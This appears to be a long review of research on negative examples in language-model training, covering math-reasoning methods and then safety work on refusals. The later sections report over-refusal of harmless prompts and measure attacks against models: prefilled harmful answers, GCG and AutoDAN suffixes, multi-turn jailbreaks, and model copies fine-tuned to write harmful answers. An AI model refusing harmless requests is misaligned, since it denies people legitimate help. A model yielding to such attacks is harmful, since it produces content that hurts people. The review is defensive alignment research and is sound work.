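Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions modelled on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on this data, then sampled more solutions from the fine-tuned models. Training on a model's own correct solutions worked about as well as training on twice as many problems with solutions from the stronger models. Even with one solution per problem, the model's own solutions did better by more than one point.

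But adding more correct solutions to the same problems stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to spurious steps. In one example, a girl has half the price of a $100 wallet and receives gifts of money from her family, and the model has to work out how much more she needs. Its solution calculates 100 × 2 = 200, never uses the result, and still reaches the right answer. SFT raises the likelihood of the useless step along with the rest. When they inserted more such steps into solutions that still ended correctly, training on those solutions left the model worse than the one that had generated them.

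To find harmful steps, the method cuts off a wrong solution after each step and samples continuations from the model. Each step's score is the chance that at least one of five continuations reaches the right answer. Suppose a single continuation succeeds 40% of the time after step one, 35% after step two, and 2% after steps three and four. The scores are then 0.92, 0.88, 0.10 and 0.10. Step three is the "first pit", the earliest step with the lowest score. The rejected response is the solution up to and including that step, and the chosen response is a complete correct solution.

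With these pairs, DPO matched SFT trained on about eight times as many synthetic problems. The factor of eight refers to the amount of data, not to accuracy or compute. Setlur and colleagues found that the error rate under SFT falls roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems. At those rates, eight times the data cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The model's own correct solutions already gave a factor of two, so the negatives account for roughly another factor of four.

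Setlur and colleagues found that pairing correct and incorrect solutions without locating the pit gave no improvement over SFT, even after they tuned β. The negatives came from the same model and the same checker in both cases, so sampling from the model was not enough to make them useful. The experiment did not include wrong solutions from another model, so it doesn't show whether those would have worked as well.

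Setlur and colleagues justify the method by linking it to reinforcement learning. A step's advantage is how much adding it changes the model's chance of success. They prove that if the two responses share every step up to the one in question, and the advantages determine which next step is preferred, DPO has the same optimum as training that weights each step by exp(advantage/β). The practical version only approximates this, because it compares a cut-off wrong solution with a complete correct one that may begin differently. It can still make good steps less likely when they come before the step where the solution goes wrong.

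Whether negatives help also depends on the starting model. In a toy path-finding task, they helped models whose SFT was stopped early but not one that had memorised its training data. The memorised steps nearly always succeeded on the training problems, so the continuations did not show that these steps would fail on new problems.

### Correcting a single step

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares single reasoning steps instead of whole solutions. The prompt contains the problem and the correct steps so far, the chosen response is a correct next step, and the rejected response is an incorrect one. Because the earlier steps are part of the prompt, training doesn't lower their probability. Training on about 10,000 such pairs for fewer than 500 training steps raised accuracy on MATH by nearly three percentage points for models with over 70 billion parameters.

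Lai and colleagues also report that self-generated data worked better than data written by people or GPT-4, which they attribute to the outside text being unlike the model's own. In their method, the model generates the correct step that replaces an error, so the comparison is mainly evidence about the source of chosen responses and less about the source of negatives.

Later work relaxed parts of this design. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) scores every step with a learned model, partly to avoid Step-DPO's reliance on people or GPT-4 to locate errors. *GPO* (2025), which also concentrates training on critical steps, improved on plain DPO by about one to seven points on each of seven reported scores. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, rather than using the model's own errors. Many developers have turned to reinforcement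 learning with verifiable rewards, in which the current policy writes new solutions throughout training and a checker scores them.

### Training on errors alone

Zhu and colleagues split this kind of reinforcement learning into two parts and tested each separately. Positive-only training uses just the correct samples, and negative-only training just the wrong ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}=-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

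They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight attempts per problem in each batch. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a set of problems from a difficult American competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
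|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, positives at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Negative-only training nearly matched PPO and GRPO on MATH with one attempt per problem, although it never directly raised the probability of a correct solution. It preserved the starting model's success rate over 256 attempts, while positive-only training reduced it by almost six points. The MATH results are more reliable than those on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

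Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how training redistributes probability. Raising the probability of one correct solution lowers that of every alternative, including other correct ones. Lowering the probability of an on-policy error, which tends to be a likely response, shifts probability to the alternatives, as in the earlier softmax example.

The probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer sum to one, however, so the two objectives above have the same gradient when averaged over all possible samples. Their different results must come from training on a limited number of samples, or from implementation details such as averaging over a response's length and making several updates per batch.

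A small example shows how sampling can matter. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method with probability 0.3, solves it by a rare method with probability 0.1, and gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6. If we treat each outcome as a single token, one step of size 1 changes the logits as follows.

| Training | Sampled response | Probability of sampling it | Common method | Rare method | Wrong answer |
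|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | Common method | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Positive only | Rare method | 0.1 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Negative only | Wrong answer | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Average for either | – | – | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 |

The averages match, but positive-only training makes the rare method less likely whenever the model uses the common one. Eight attempts have a 43% chance of not including the rare method, so the model can mostly lose it before sampling it often enough to keep it. Negative-only training makes both methods more likely at every update.

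Performance fell noticeably after hundreds of updates of negative-only training, but not when Zhu and colleagues kept the positives at a tenth of their weight. They tested only Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics and so have many correct alternatives that can gain the probability taken from wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also caution that results from negative-only training may not explain the effect of negatives when they are used with positives, as in PPO and GRPO.

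### Giving old errors less weight

Zhu and colleagues used only on-policy negatives. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies how training should change when the samples come from an older policy or another model. Its method weights each sample's log-probability by r − V, where r is the reward and V is an adjustable baseline. If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, a baseline of 0.5 gives them weights of +0.5 and −0.5. Lowering the baseline to 0.2 changes the weights to +0.8 and −0.2, and at a baseline of 0 the wrong answers have no effect.

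When the samples come from the current policy, the baseline doesn't alter the average gradient, for the same reason that unfiltered negatives cancel in Goodfellow's calculation. With samples from an older policy μ, lowering the baseline by δ adds a term that does not cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r-V+\delta)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r-V)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

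Arnal and colleagues prove that the policy improves if the baseline is no higher than the expected reward, and they support this with a simple simulation and experiments with language models on reasoning tasks. Their intuition is that a model has little to learn from failures it is unlikely to produce itself.

The added term is SFT on everything the older policy generated, right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret the method this way. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from keeping the policy close to its data, much as Song and colleagues' online samples do, rather than from old errors being uninformative.

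Independent results are mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that the method averaged 48.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO. It scored nine points higher than GRPO on a 500-problem version of MATH but lower on the AMC and both AIME competition sets.

*ASymPO* (2026) aims to restore the balance between positives and negatives instead of favouring positives. It notes that a response's contribution to the loss depends on its negative log-probability under the current policy as well as its reward. With equal and opposite advantages, a stale negative that averages 2.0 per token on this measure contributes four times as much as a positive that averages 0.5. It is therefore unsettled whether stale negatives should have less weight than positives or only be kept from having too much.

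### Negatives from a smaller model

The strongest recent case for outside negatives comes from distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions, and each token earns the reward

$$R_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the student gives a token probability 0.30 and the teacher 0.05, the reward is −1.8 and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.60, the reward is +0.7. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps this reward but uses a smaller, weaker model from the student's family, called the negative policy, to write some or all of the solutions. The negative policy's tokens get a negative reward on average if its distribution is closer to the student's than to the teacher's, but training still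 raises the probability of any token that the teacher considers more likely than the student does.

Solutions from Qwen3-0.6B raised Qwen3-1.7B's average mathematics score from 48.3 with ordinary distillation to 56.3 when its extended reasoning mode was off. With the mode on, the average over 13 benchmarks in mathematics, code and science rose less, from 49.7 to 51.6.

Hwang and colleagues then tested whether any change in the source of the solutions would help. Solutions from larger models, including the teacher, gave worse results than the student's own. They also tried making the student's solutions worse by sampling more randomly, asking it to answer at an elementary-school level, or removing three of its layers.

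| Source of the solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student | 42.9 |
| Student, more random sampling | 43.8 |
| Student, elementary-school prompt | 43.9 |
| Student, three layers removed | 42.1 |
| Smaller model | 46.3 |

The outside solutions, from the smaller model, clearly worked better than the student's own, and their lower quality alone doesn't explain the gain. But they are not negatives in the DPO sense, because the teacher scores every token and can reward the good ones. Using them also changes the text before each token, so the student trains on recovering from different mistakes. The ablations don't separate that benefit from the effect of making the smaller model's habits less likely in the student.

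### What carries over to refusals

Style does not affect whether a mathematics answer is correct, but the quality of a refusal depends partly on its wording. For example, a developer may want refusals to be polite rather than curt. Labelling refusals therefore depends on a judge's preferences, which the mathematics experiments avoid by checking answers for correctness.

In mathematics, probability removed from negative examples is also more likely to move to useful outputs. Zhu and colleagues' starting model could solve nearly every MATH problem within 256 attempts, so negative-only training could raise the probability of correct solutions the model already produced. A model that almost never refuses the bank request has few refusals that could become more likely in this way.

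Varied outputs are useful in mathematics because a checker can pick out one correct solution from 256 attempts. For refusals, the same variety is a risk, since an attacker can also try repeatedly. A model that complies with requests for a scam message only 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of producing at least one in 256 independent attempts.

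## Experiments in refusal training

Two groups of researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests using pairs of the models' own responses, and their results conflict. In one experiment, such pairs produced safer models than any other data tested. In the other, they cut one model's refusal rate by more than half. Whether the two responses in a pair differ in behavior explains this conflict better than who wrote them.

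### Seven ways to build a preference pair

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources of preference data on six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and trained each model with DPO on each set.

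The safety test gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A second, cruder measure counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. The table gives attack success rates, with averages over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Average | Average, keyword measure |
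|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own, by reward model | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 14% | 54% |
| Best from 11 models, by reward model | Worst from the same models | 30% | 22% | 36% |
| SafeRLHF response that people preferred | The other SafeRLHF response | 27% | 26% | 74% |
| Best from six models of similar size, by reward model | Worst from the same models | 26% | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56% | 54% | 77% |
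| A larger model's | The model's own | 50% | 55% | 85% |
| SafeRLHF response that people preferred | The model's own | 64% | 57% | 86% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. But the source of the rejected responses can't account for the difference between the best row and the three worst, because the model wrote the rejected responses in all four. The best row differs from the three worst in that the model also wrote the chosen responses, and a reward model ranked the rejected responses below them.

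### A change of negative alone

Two of the seven datasets use the responses that people preferred in SafeRLHF as the chosen responses. The first uses SafeRLHF's other response as the negative, and the second uses the model's own response. Wang and colleagues don't single out this comparison, but it changes only the rejected response, which few experiments do. Switching to the model's own negatives raised attack success in all six models, from 27% to 64% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4% to 31% for Mistral-7B-v0.1.

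The outside negatives worked far better here, but their source wasn't the only difference. People had compared the two SafeRLHF responses, whereas nobody checked that the model's own response was worse than the preferred one. Some of the model's responses were probably refusals, since it had already been through SFT on safety data. If it answers the bank request with "I can't help with that" and SafeRLHF's preferred answer is a longer warning about fraud, DPO lowers the probability of a good refusal.

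Using the model's own outputs as negatives also made it easy to guess from style which response was rejected. Both responses in a SafeRLHF pair come from a family of similar models, so their style is a poor guide to which one people preferred. When the rejected response is always the model's own, the policy can take the shortcut that He and colleagues suspected and change only its style.

The formula for the minimum of the DPO loss does not predict this. If GPT-4o complies with harmful requests less often than the policy does, compliance is rarer among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, so minimizing the loss should make the policy comply less often. But a network can lower the loss on every pair by learning to write like GPT-4o, without refusing more often.

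### The separability test

The training curves support this explanation. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's responses were chosen over the model's own, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the pairs were ranked responses from the model itself. A DPO pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient once its margin is large, so the GPT-4o pairs soon had little effect on training.

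Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response, to tell chosen from rejected responses. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly every chosen response close to 1 and nearly every rejected one close to 0. On the model's own pairs, the two groups' scores overlapped. Across all six models and seven datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. It was high when the classifier separated the responses almost perfectly, and also when the responses were very hard to tell apart. Pairs that are very hard to tell apart may differ too little in safety or even have contradictory labels.

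High separability isn't necessarily a fault, however. A classifier could also separate polite refusals from complete scam messages almost perfectly, and refusal training is supposed to teach that difference. The test measures how easily a classifier can tell the two groups apart, but not whether it relies on differences in safety or in style.

The researchers tested which cues mattered by removing three of them in turn from the pairs that set SafeRLHF's preferred responses against the model's own. Attack success started at 51%, which matches only Llama-2-7B's rate among the six models.

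- The model's own responses were longer, so they matched the average lengths of the two groups. Attack success was 49%.
- They deleted formatting debris such as speaker labels and list symbols, and it was 60%.
- They kept only pairs in which GPT-4 had rated both responses equally relevant to the prompt, and it was 53%.

A rate near 50% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of these changes is clearly different from chance. The controls make it unlikely that any one of these cues is the whole cause. They don't rule out style in general, because removing one cue leaves the others, any of which may be enough to identify the author. None of the controls tested whether the model's own response was harmful.

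### What the comparison can establish

With 100 test prompts, the gap between 16% and 56% for Llama-3.1-8B is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between 16% and 27% is less certain. For Qwen2-7B, the model's own pairs did only slightly better than pairs from all 11 models (27% against 30%).

Some of the datasets rank differently on the keyword measure, where pairs from all 11 models did best, or tied for best, with each of the six models. After Mistral-7B-v0.1 was trained on the human-labelled pairs, 90% of its answers contained no stock refusal phrase, but GPT-4o gave only 4% of them the top score for harm. The others may have been evasive, harmless, or harmful enough for a 4, which still counts as safe. The three datasets that pair an outside chosen response with the model's own rejected one did worst on average on both measures. That result is therefore more secure than the finding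 that self-generated pairs did best, though a repeat with prompts from HH-RLHF, another safety dataset, also favoured them.

Wang and colleagues also report no results for the models before DPO, so we can't tell whether the worst datasets made the models less safe or merely failed to improve them. They didn't measure over-refusal either, so the safest models may have refused more harmless requests.

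They describe the problem as specific to safety because the same recipes, applied to general prompts, barely changed scores on five multiple-choice benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages ranged from 56% to 58%. But multiple-choice scores don't depend much on how a model writes. He et al. tested open-ended answers and found damage, so the weakness of these pairs probably extends beyond safety.

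### Refusals trained against refusals

Razin and colleagues started from two models that already refused most harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. Before training, they sampled two responses from each model for every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful instructions. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. They always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and when both responses were of the same type, they used a small reward model to pick the preferred one. They trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

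The training was meant only to increase refusals, with no attempt to keep the models helpful. But the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on the test prompts. After training, the models gave harmful answers to some prompts for which they had originally produced two refusals.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. If a model had the same chance of refusing every prompt, both samples would be refusals about 55% of the time for Llama and 65% for Gemma. The models therefore probably refused some prompts almost every time, so a second sample for those prompts was rarely a non-refusal. Training then favoured one refusal over another, and likelihood displacement lowered the probability of both. Choosing at random between responses of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's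 preferences were not the cause.

Three changes prevented the drop:

- An SFT term on the chosen response stopped the refusal rate from falling.
- Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, by a length-normalised version of the CHES score, raised it further than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back.
- SORRY-Bench's own "gold" responses, which came from a varied set of models and which people had labelled, caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals.

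If the researchers used all 450 SORRY-Bench prompts, the filtered dataset, which was 5% of the training portion, had only about 19 pairs. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have the lowest similarity scores, so the filter mostly selected pairs that differ in behaviour.

The gold pairs are the most relevant to the question of source. They are fully off-policy and did no harm, while the unfiltered self-generated pairs did a great deal. But the gold dataset changed the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, and people had sorted it by behaviour, so this result doesn't show that off-policy negatives are inherently better.

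### Why the two experiments disagree

The choice of starting models may be part of the explanation. Razin and colleagues used models that already refused at least three-quarters of the prompts, and a model like that seldom produces a harmful answer to learn from. But the same models did well with filtered or gold pairs, so other factors must matter too. The refusal rate also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. The chosen response in those pairs is itself a harmful answer, so training on them could reduce refusals whatever the starting rate.

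The number of samples probably matters more. Wang and colleagues sampled several responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst, which makes the pair more likely to contain one refusal and one harmful answer. If the model refuses a prompt with probability q and the samples are independent, n samples include both behaviours with probability 1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of refusing | 2 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples |
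|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | above 99.9% |
| 75% | 38% | 90% | above 99.9% |
| 95% | 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% | 28% |

When the model almost always refuses, even 32 samples often contain only refusals. Pairing the best and worst of them then gives two refusals that differ mainly in wording. Developers who draw more samples should therefore also check that the two responses behave differently, and leave out prompts where they don't.

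The best-supported explanation is that the results depend on whether the paired responses differ in behaviour or only in wording. Razin and colleagues tested this most directly, by filtering pairs from the same models and prompts. The explanation also fits the results of Wang and colleagues if their reward model usually ranked refusals above harmful answers, but they don't report how many of their pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer.

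The two papers seem to conflict on how different the chosen and rejected responses should be. The refusal rates improved with the least similar pairs, while the safest models in *More is Less* were trained on pairs that were moderately hard for a classifier to separate. Both results can hold if a refusal and a harmful answer from the same model differ in behaviour but share a style. The pairs to avoid would then be two similar refusals and two responses from recognisably different authors. No experiment has tested this directly by varying the author of the harmful answer while holding the behaviour in each pair fixed.

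### Separate losses for refusals and harmful answers

If a model seldom writes harmful answers, a developer can train a copy of it to do so. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of each model on 110 harmful examples and had the copy answer 400 harmful requests. The original model wrote the refusals, and people reviewed every pair. The harmful answers, used as negatives, are off-policy, but they come from a model similar to the policy.

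Their main argument is that DPO is a poor loss for refusals, because its push on the refusal depends on the gap between the two responses. Suppose the reference model refuses the bank request with probability 0.2 and writes the scam message with probability 0.6. Training cuts the scam message to 0.0002, but the lost probability goes to the "training course" answer, and the refusal stays at 0.2. With β = 0.5, the margin is about 4 and the weight on both pushes has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02, so DPO has almost stopped promoting the refusal even though the model still refuses only one time in five.

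Another objection is that updates can make harmful responses outside the training pairs more likely. The calculations behind both objections treat a response as a single token, so they explain the direction of an effect better than its size.

Dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR) gives each response its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\,y_{l,<k})+\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

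The left-hand term is SFT on the refusal, but the model first sees the request and the opening of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point k, and has to refuse from there. The right-hand term applies NPO, the unlearning loss, to the harmful answer. The refusal's weight no longer depends on how far the harmful answer's probability has fallen. Training also includes 400 ordinary instructions to preserve general ability.

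A weighted version, W-DOOR, increases the weight of refusal tokens that are more probable under a safety-trained model than under the reference model. If "cannot" has a probability of 0.6 under the safety-trained model and 0.1 under the reference model, the default setting multiplies that token's weight by about 1.4.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The attacks write the beginning of the model's answer, add text found by automated search, or work towards the harmful request over several turns. The last column gives the share of prompts the model refused in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

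| Training | Started answer | Added text (GCG) | Added text (AutoDAN) | Several turns | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

SFT and DOOR train on the same refusals, so comparing them shows the effect of adding harmful answers as negative examples. The harmful answers reduced attack success by 4 to 5 points on the two kinds of added text, but by less than 2 on started answers, where SFT alone had already achieved most of the improvement. In the multi-turn test, attacks succeeded in two fewer conversations out of 94. On Gemma-2-2B, adding the harmful answers lowered attack success on one kind of added text from 15.6% to 10.6% and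 made almost no difference on started answers, while the multi-turn result was slightly worse.

Results also depended on how training used the negative examples. DPO trained on the same harmful answers as DOOR, yet it did worse than SFT, which used no harmful answers, when an attacker wrote the start of the model's answer. After a harmful opening, the DPO model assigned refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model did. When Zhao and colleagues directly lowered the log-probability of harmful answers, general ability dropped sharply, which is consistent with the earlier unlearning experiments that led to NPO.

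Another ablation removed the harmful openings from the training data. This made every method weaker against attacks that start the model's answer for it, particularly when the supplied text was longer, but the openings had helped SFT and DOOR more than DPO. All the methods trained on pairs from the same sources, so the results compare loss functions and can't show whether a fine-tuned copy is a good source of negatives.

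### Adding the policy's own tokens to the negative

In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data, 400 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a rejected response. They trained five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and tested them against seven multi-turn attacks, although the training data was all single-turn.

Their method, TRACE, changes both sides of the pair. For the refusal, it weights tokens by comparing the reference model with a copy that no longer tends to refuse. A token's score is its log-probability under the reference model minus its log-probability under the copy, and its total is that score plus half the next token's total. In "I cannot help", suppose "I" scores 0.6, "cannot" scores 1.0, and later words score zero. The totals for "I" and "cannot" are then 1.1 and 1.0, so "I" gets more weight for leading into the refusal.

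In the rejected response, TRACE penalizes only the ten positions where the policy has most increased the rejected token's probability relative to the reference model. At each position, it trains the policy away from both the rejected token and the policy's own ten most likely next tokens. The harmful text is fixed, but training picks these extra tokens from the current policy at every step, so TRACE combines off-policy and on-policy negatives. CRINGE does the reverse and raises the probability of the model's likely alternatives.

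The aim is to stop probability from moving from one harmful wording to another, as it did from "Absolutely" to "Sure" in the earlier example. The gradient achieves this only under a condition. Let P be the policy's total probability for the rejected token and the ten likely ones, and let λ be the share of the target that TRACE spreads over this group. The update lowers the logit of a likely alternative only if

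$$P<\lambda\le 1$$

When a model is confident, its ten most likely tokens hold almost all the probability, so P is close to 1 and the condition usually fails. In the "Absolutely" example, P equals 1 and "Sure" still gains probability. When the condition fails, the extra tokens only weaken the ordinary push on the rejected token. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't guarantee a lower probability for every alternative, and that the alternatives can include safe tokens, such as the "I" that opens a refusal.

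Their ablations on Llama-3.1-8B separate the two sides of the method. The figures are average success rates over the seven multi-turn attacks.

| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9% |
| DPO with TRACE's weights on refusal tokens | 41.3% |
| TRACE without the weights on refusal tokens | 50.4% |
| TRACE without the loss on rejected responses | 34.9% |
| TRACE with ordinary NPO on rejected responses | 38.7% |
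| Full TRACE | 27.1% |

Removing the refusal weights worsened the result by 23 points, and removing the negatives worsened it by 8. As in the DOOR experiments, the treatment of the refusal had a larger effect than the negatives. More surprisingly, ordinary NPO, which pushes down the fixed harmful response, did slightly worse than using no negatives. TRACE's targeted version helped, but it changes the positions, the tokens and the form of the loss together, so the benefit may not come from sampling tokens from the policy.

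Comparisons with other methods in the paper need caution. The seven attacks have identical success rates against the original Llama-3.1-8B and the original Qwen-3.5-27B, which is unlikely to be chance. With W-DOOR, the rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.6-27B also match on six of the seven attacks. The ablations are less likely to be affected because they compare versions of one model. Li and colleagues also show a case where their judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked an attack as successful although the model had refused.

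TRACE made the model safer but also increased over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.5% of harmless XSTest prompts before training and 17.2% afterwards. TRACE penalizes large updates, and changing the penalty's radius raised this rate to as much as 47.5%. At the smallest radius tested above zero, the model refused 12.2% of harmless prompts, close to W-DOOR's 11.8%, but its average attack success rate was 31.3%, compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR. If the W-DOOR figures are sound, more refusal overall doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement.

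These XSTest rates aren't comparable with those in the DOOR experiments, where the untrained Llama-3-8B refused 40.9%. The models differ slightly, and Zhao and colleagues count 350 harmless prompts, whereas a later study of over-refusal counts 250. If the larger set includes some harmful prompts, correct refusals would inflate its rate.

### Contrast between prompts to reduce over-refusal

The later study, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), contrasts prompts instead of responses. The prompt "How to kill a Python process", for example, is harmless but shares words with requests for violence. As SFT on refusals made models reject a larger share of harmful prompts, it also made them reject a larger share of harmless ones like this.

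To explain this, Lu and colleagues use the factor in Ren and Sutherland's account that measures how strongly training on one example changes the model's output on another. They estimated it for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 25 ordinary prompts. The factor was large between the first two groups from the start, and SFT barely changed it, so refusals learned on one group spread to the other.

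Their remedy is an extra stage before refusal training. This stage uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones with similar wording to train the lower half of the network to represent the two groups differently. The pairs of prompts that the model distinguishes least well get the largest corrections. Ordinary SFT follows, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals from GPT-4o. One comparison method skips the extra stage, and another adds the harmless prompts, paired with helpful answers, to the SFT data.

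The table shows how often each model answered harmless prompts in two benchmarks, OR-Bench and PHTest, and how often its responses to harmful prompts were safe.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| | SFT with harmless prompts added | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| | Contrast stage, then SFT | 83% | 86% | 81% |
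| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 34% | 80% | 95% |
| | SFT with harmless prompts added | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| | Contrast stage, then SFT | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 59% | 85% | 93% |
| | SFT with harmless prompts added | 59% | 85% | 91% |
| | Contrast stage, then SFT | 85% | 90% | 91% |

The contrast stage reduced over-refusal in every model with little or no loss of safety. Adding the same harmless prompts to SFT reduced it much less. Scores on XSTest were higher still, but the contrast stage had trained on the XSTest prompts, so these two benchmarks are a fairer test. However, the evaluation used a filter for refusal words, so an unhelpful answer without such words counted as a success.

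Llama-3-8B also lost some knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on a set of difficult science questions and from 45% to 39% on another science test. A language-model judge preferred its answers to those of the model with SFT alone 46% of the time. Two other methods, which reduce refusals by changing the model's internal activations, scored about the same on Llama-3-8B (45.5% and 46.2%).

None of this training uses rejected responses, so it doesn't test whether refusals make good negatives for harmless requests. A more direct contrast would use the same refusal as the negative for the grandmother request and as the chosen response to the bank request, because a policy couldn't satisfy both pairs by refusing more often in general. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues didn't include such pairs either. To protect helpfulness, the DOOR experiments used ordinary instructions, and TRACE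 used its penalty on large updates.

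## What published training recipes use as negatives

Training reports seldom explain why a recipe worked. Most describe one finished model and don't compare it with one trained on different negatives. A developer who tries several sources of negatives will usually publish only the one that worked. Developers also borrow data and settings from each other, so agreement between recipes is weaker evidence for a choice of negatives than it seems.

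### Recipes for general preference data

The Llama 3 and Tülu 3 training recipes, both from 2024, used many rejected responses that were close to the policy's own outputs. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, people compared responses from two of Meta's recent models, and DPO mostly used the newest comparisons. For Tülu 3, a language-model judge compared responses from a pool of models that included the one in training, and a single DPO stage followed.

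The Allen Institute for AI stopped drawing responses from a pool of models when it trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that a judge needs responses from many different models, and few reasoning models had openly available reasoning traces. Instead, Qwen 3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, for 200,000 prompts. The developers trained on the pairs once. They filtered only the chosen responses because they thought an incorrect rejected response might still provide a useful contrast.

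Olmo's developers took the idea for their negatives from the delta learning experiments, and they report one result that supports it. Further SFT on Qwen 3 32B's reasoning made Olmo worse, while DPO on pairs with that reasoning as the chosen response improved it. So the negatives seem to have supplied something that the chosen responses alone did not. But this doesn't show that Qwen 3 0.6B was a better source of negatives than Olmo itself, because the developers report no run that used Olmo's own failures.

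For the version without extended reasoning, they combined the Qwen pairs with pairs that a GPT model had judged. They first tried to update the older judging method with a newer judge and newer models in the pool, but this brought no gains and even did harm. This may be because newer models all write fairly good responses, which leaves less contrast within a pair.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
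|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
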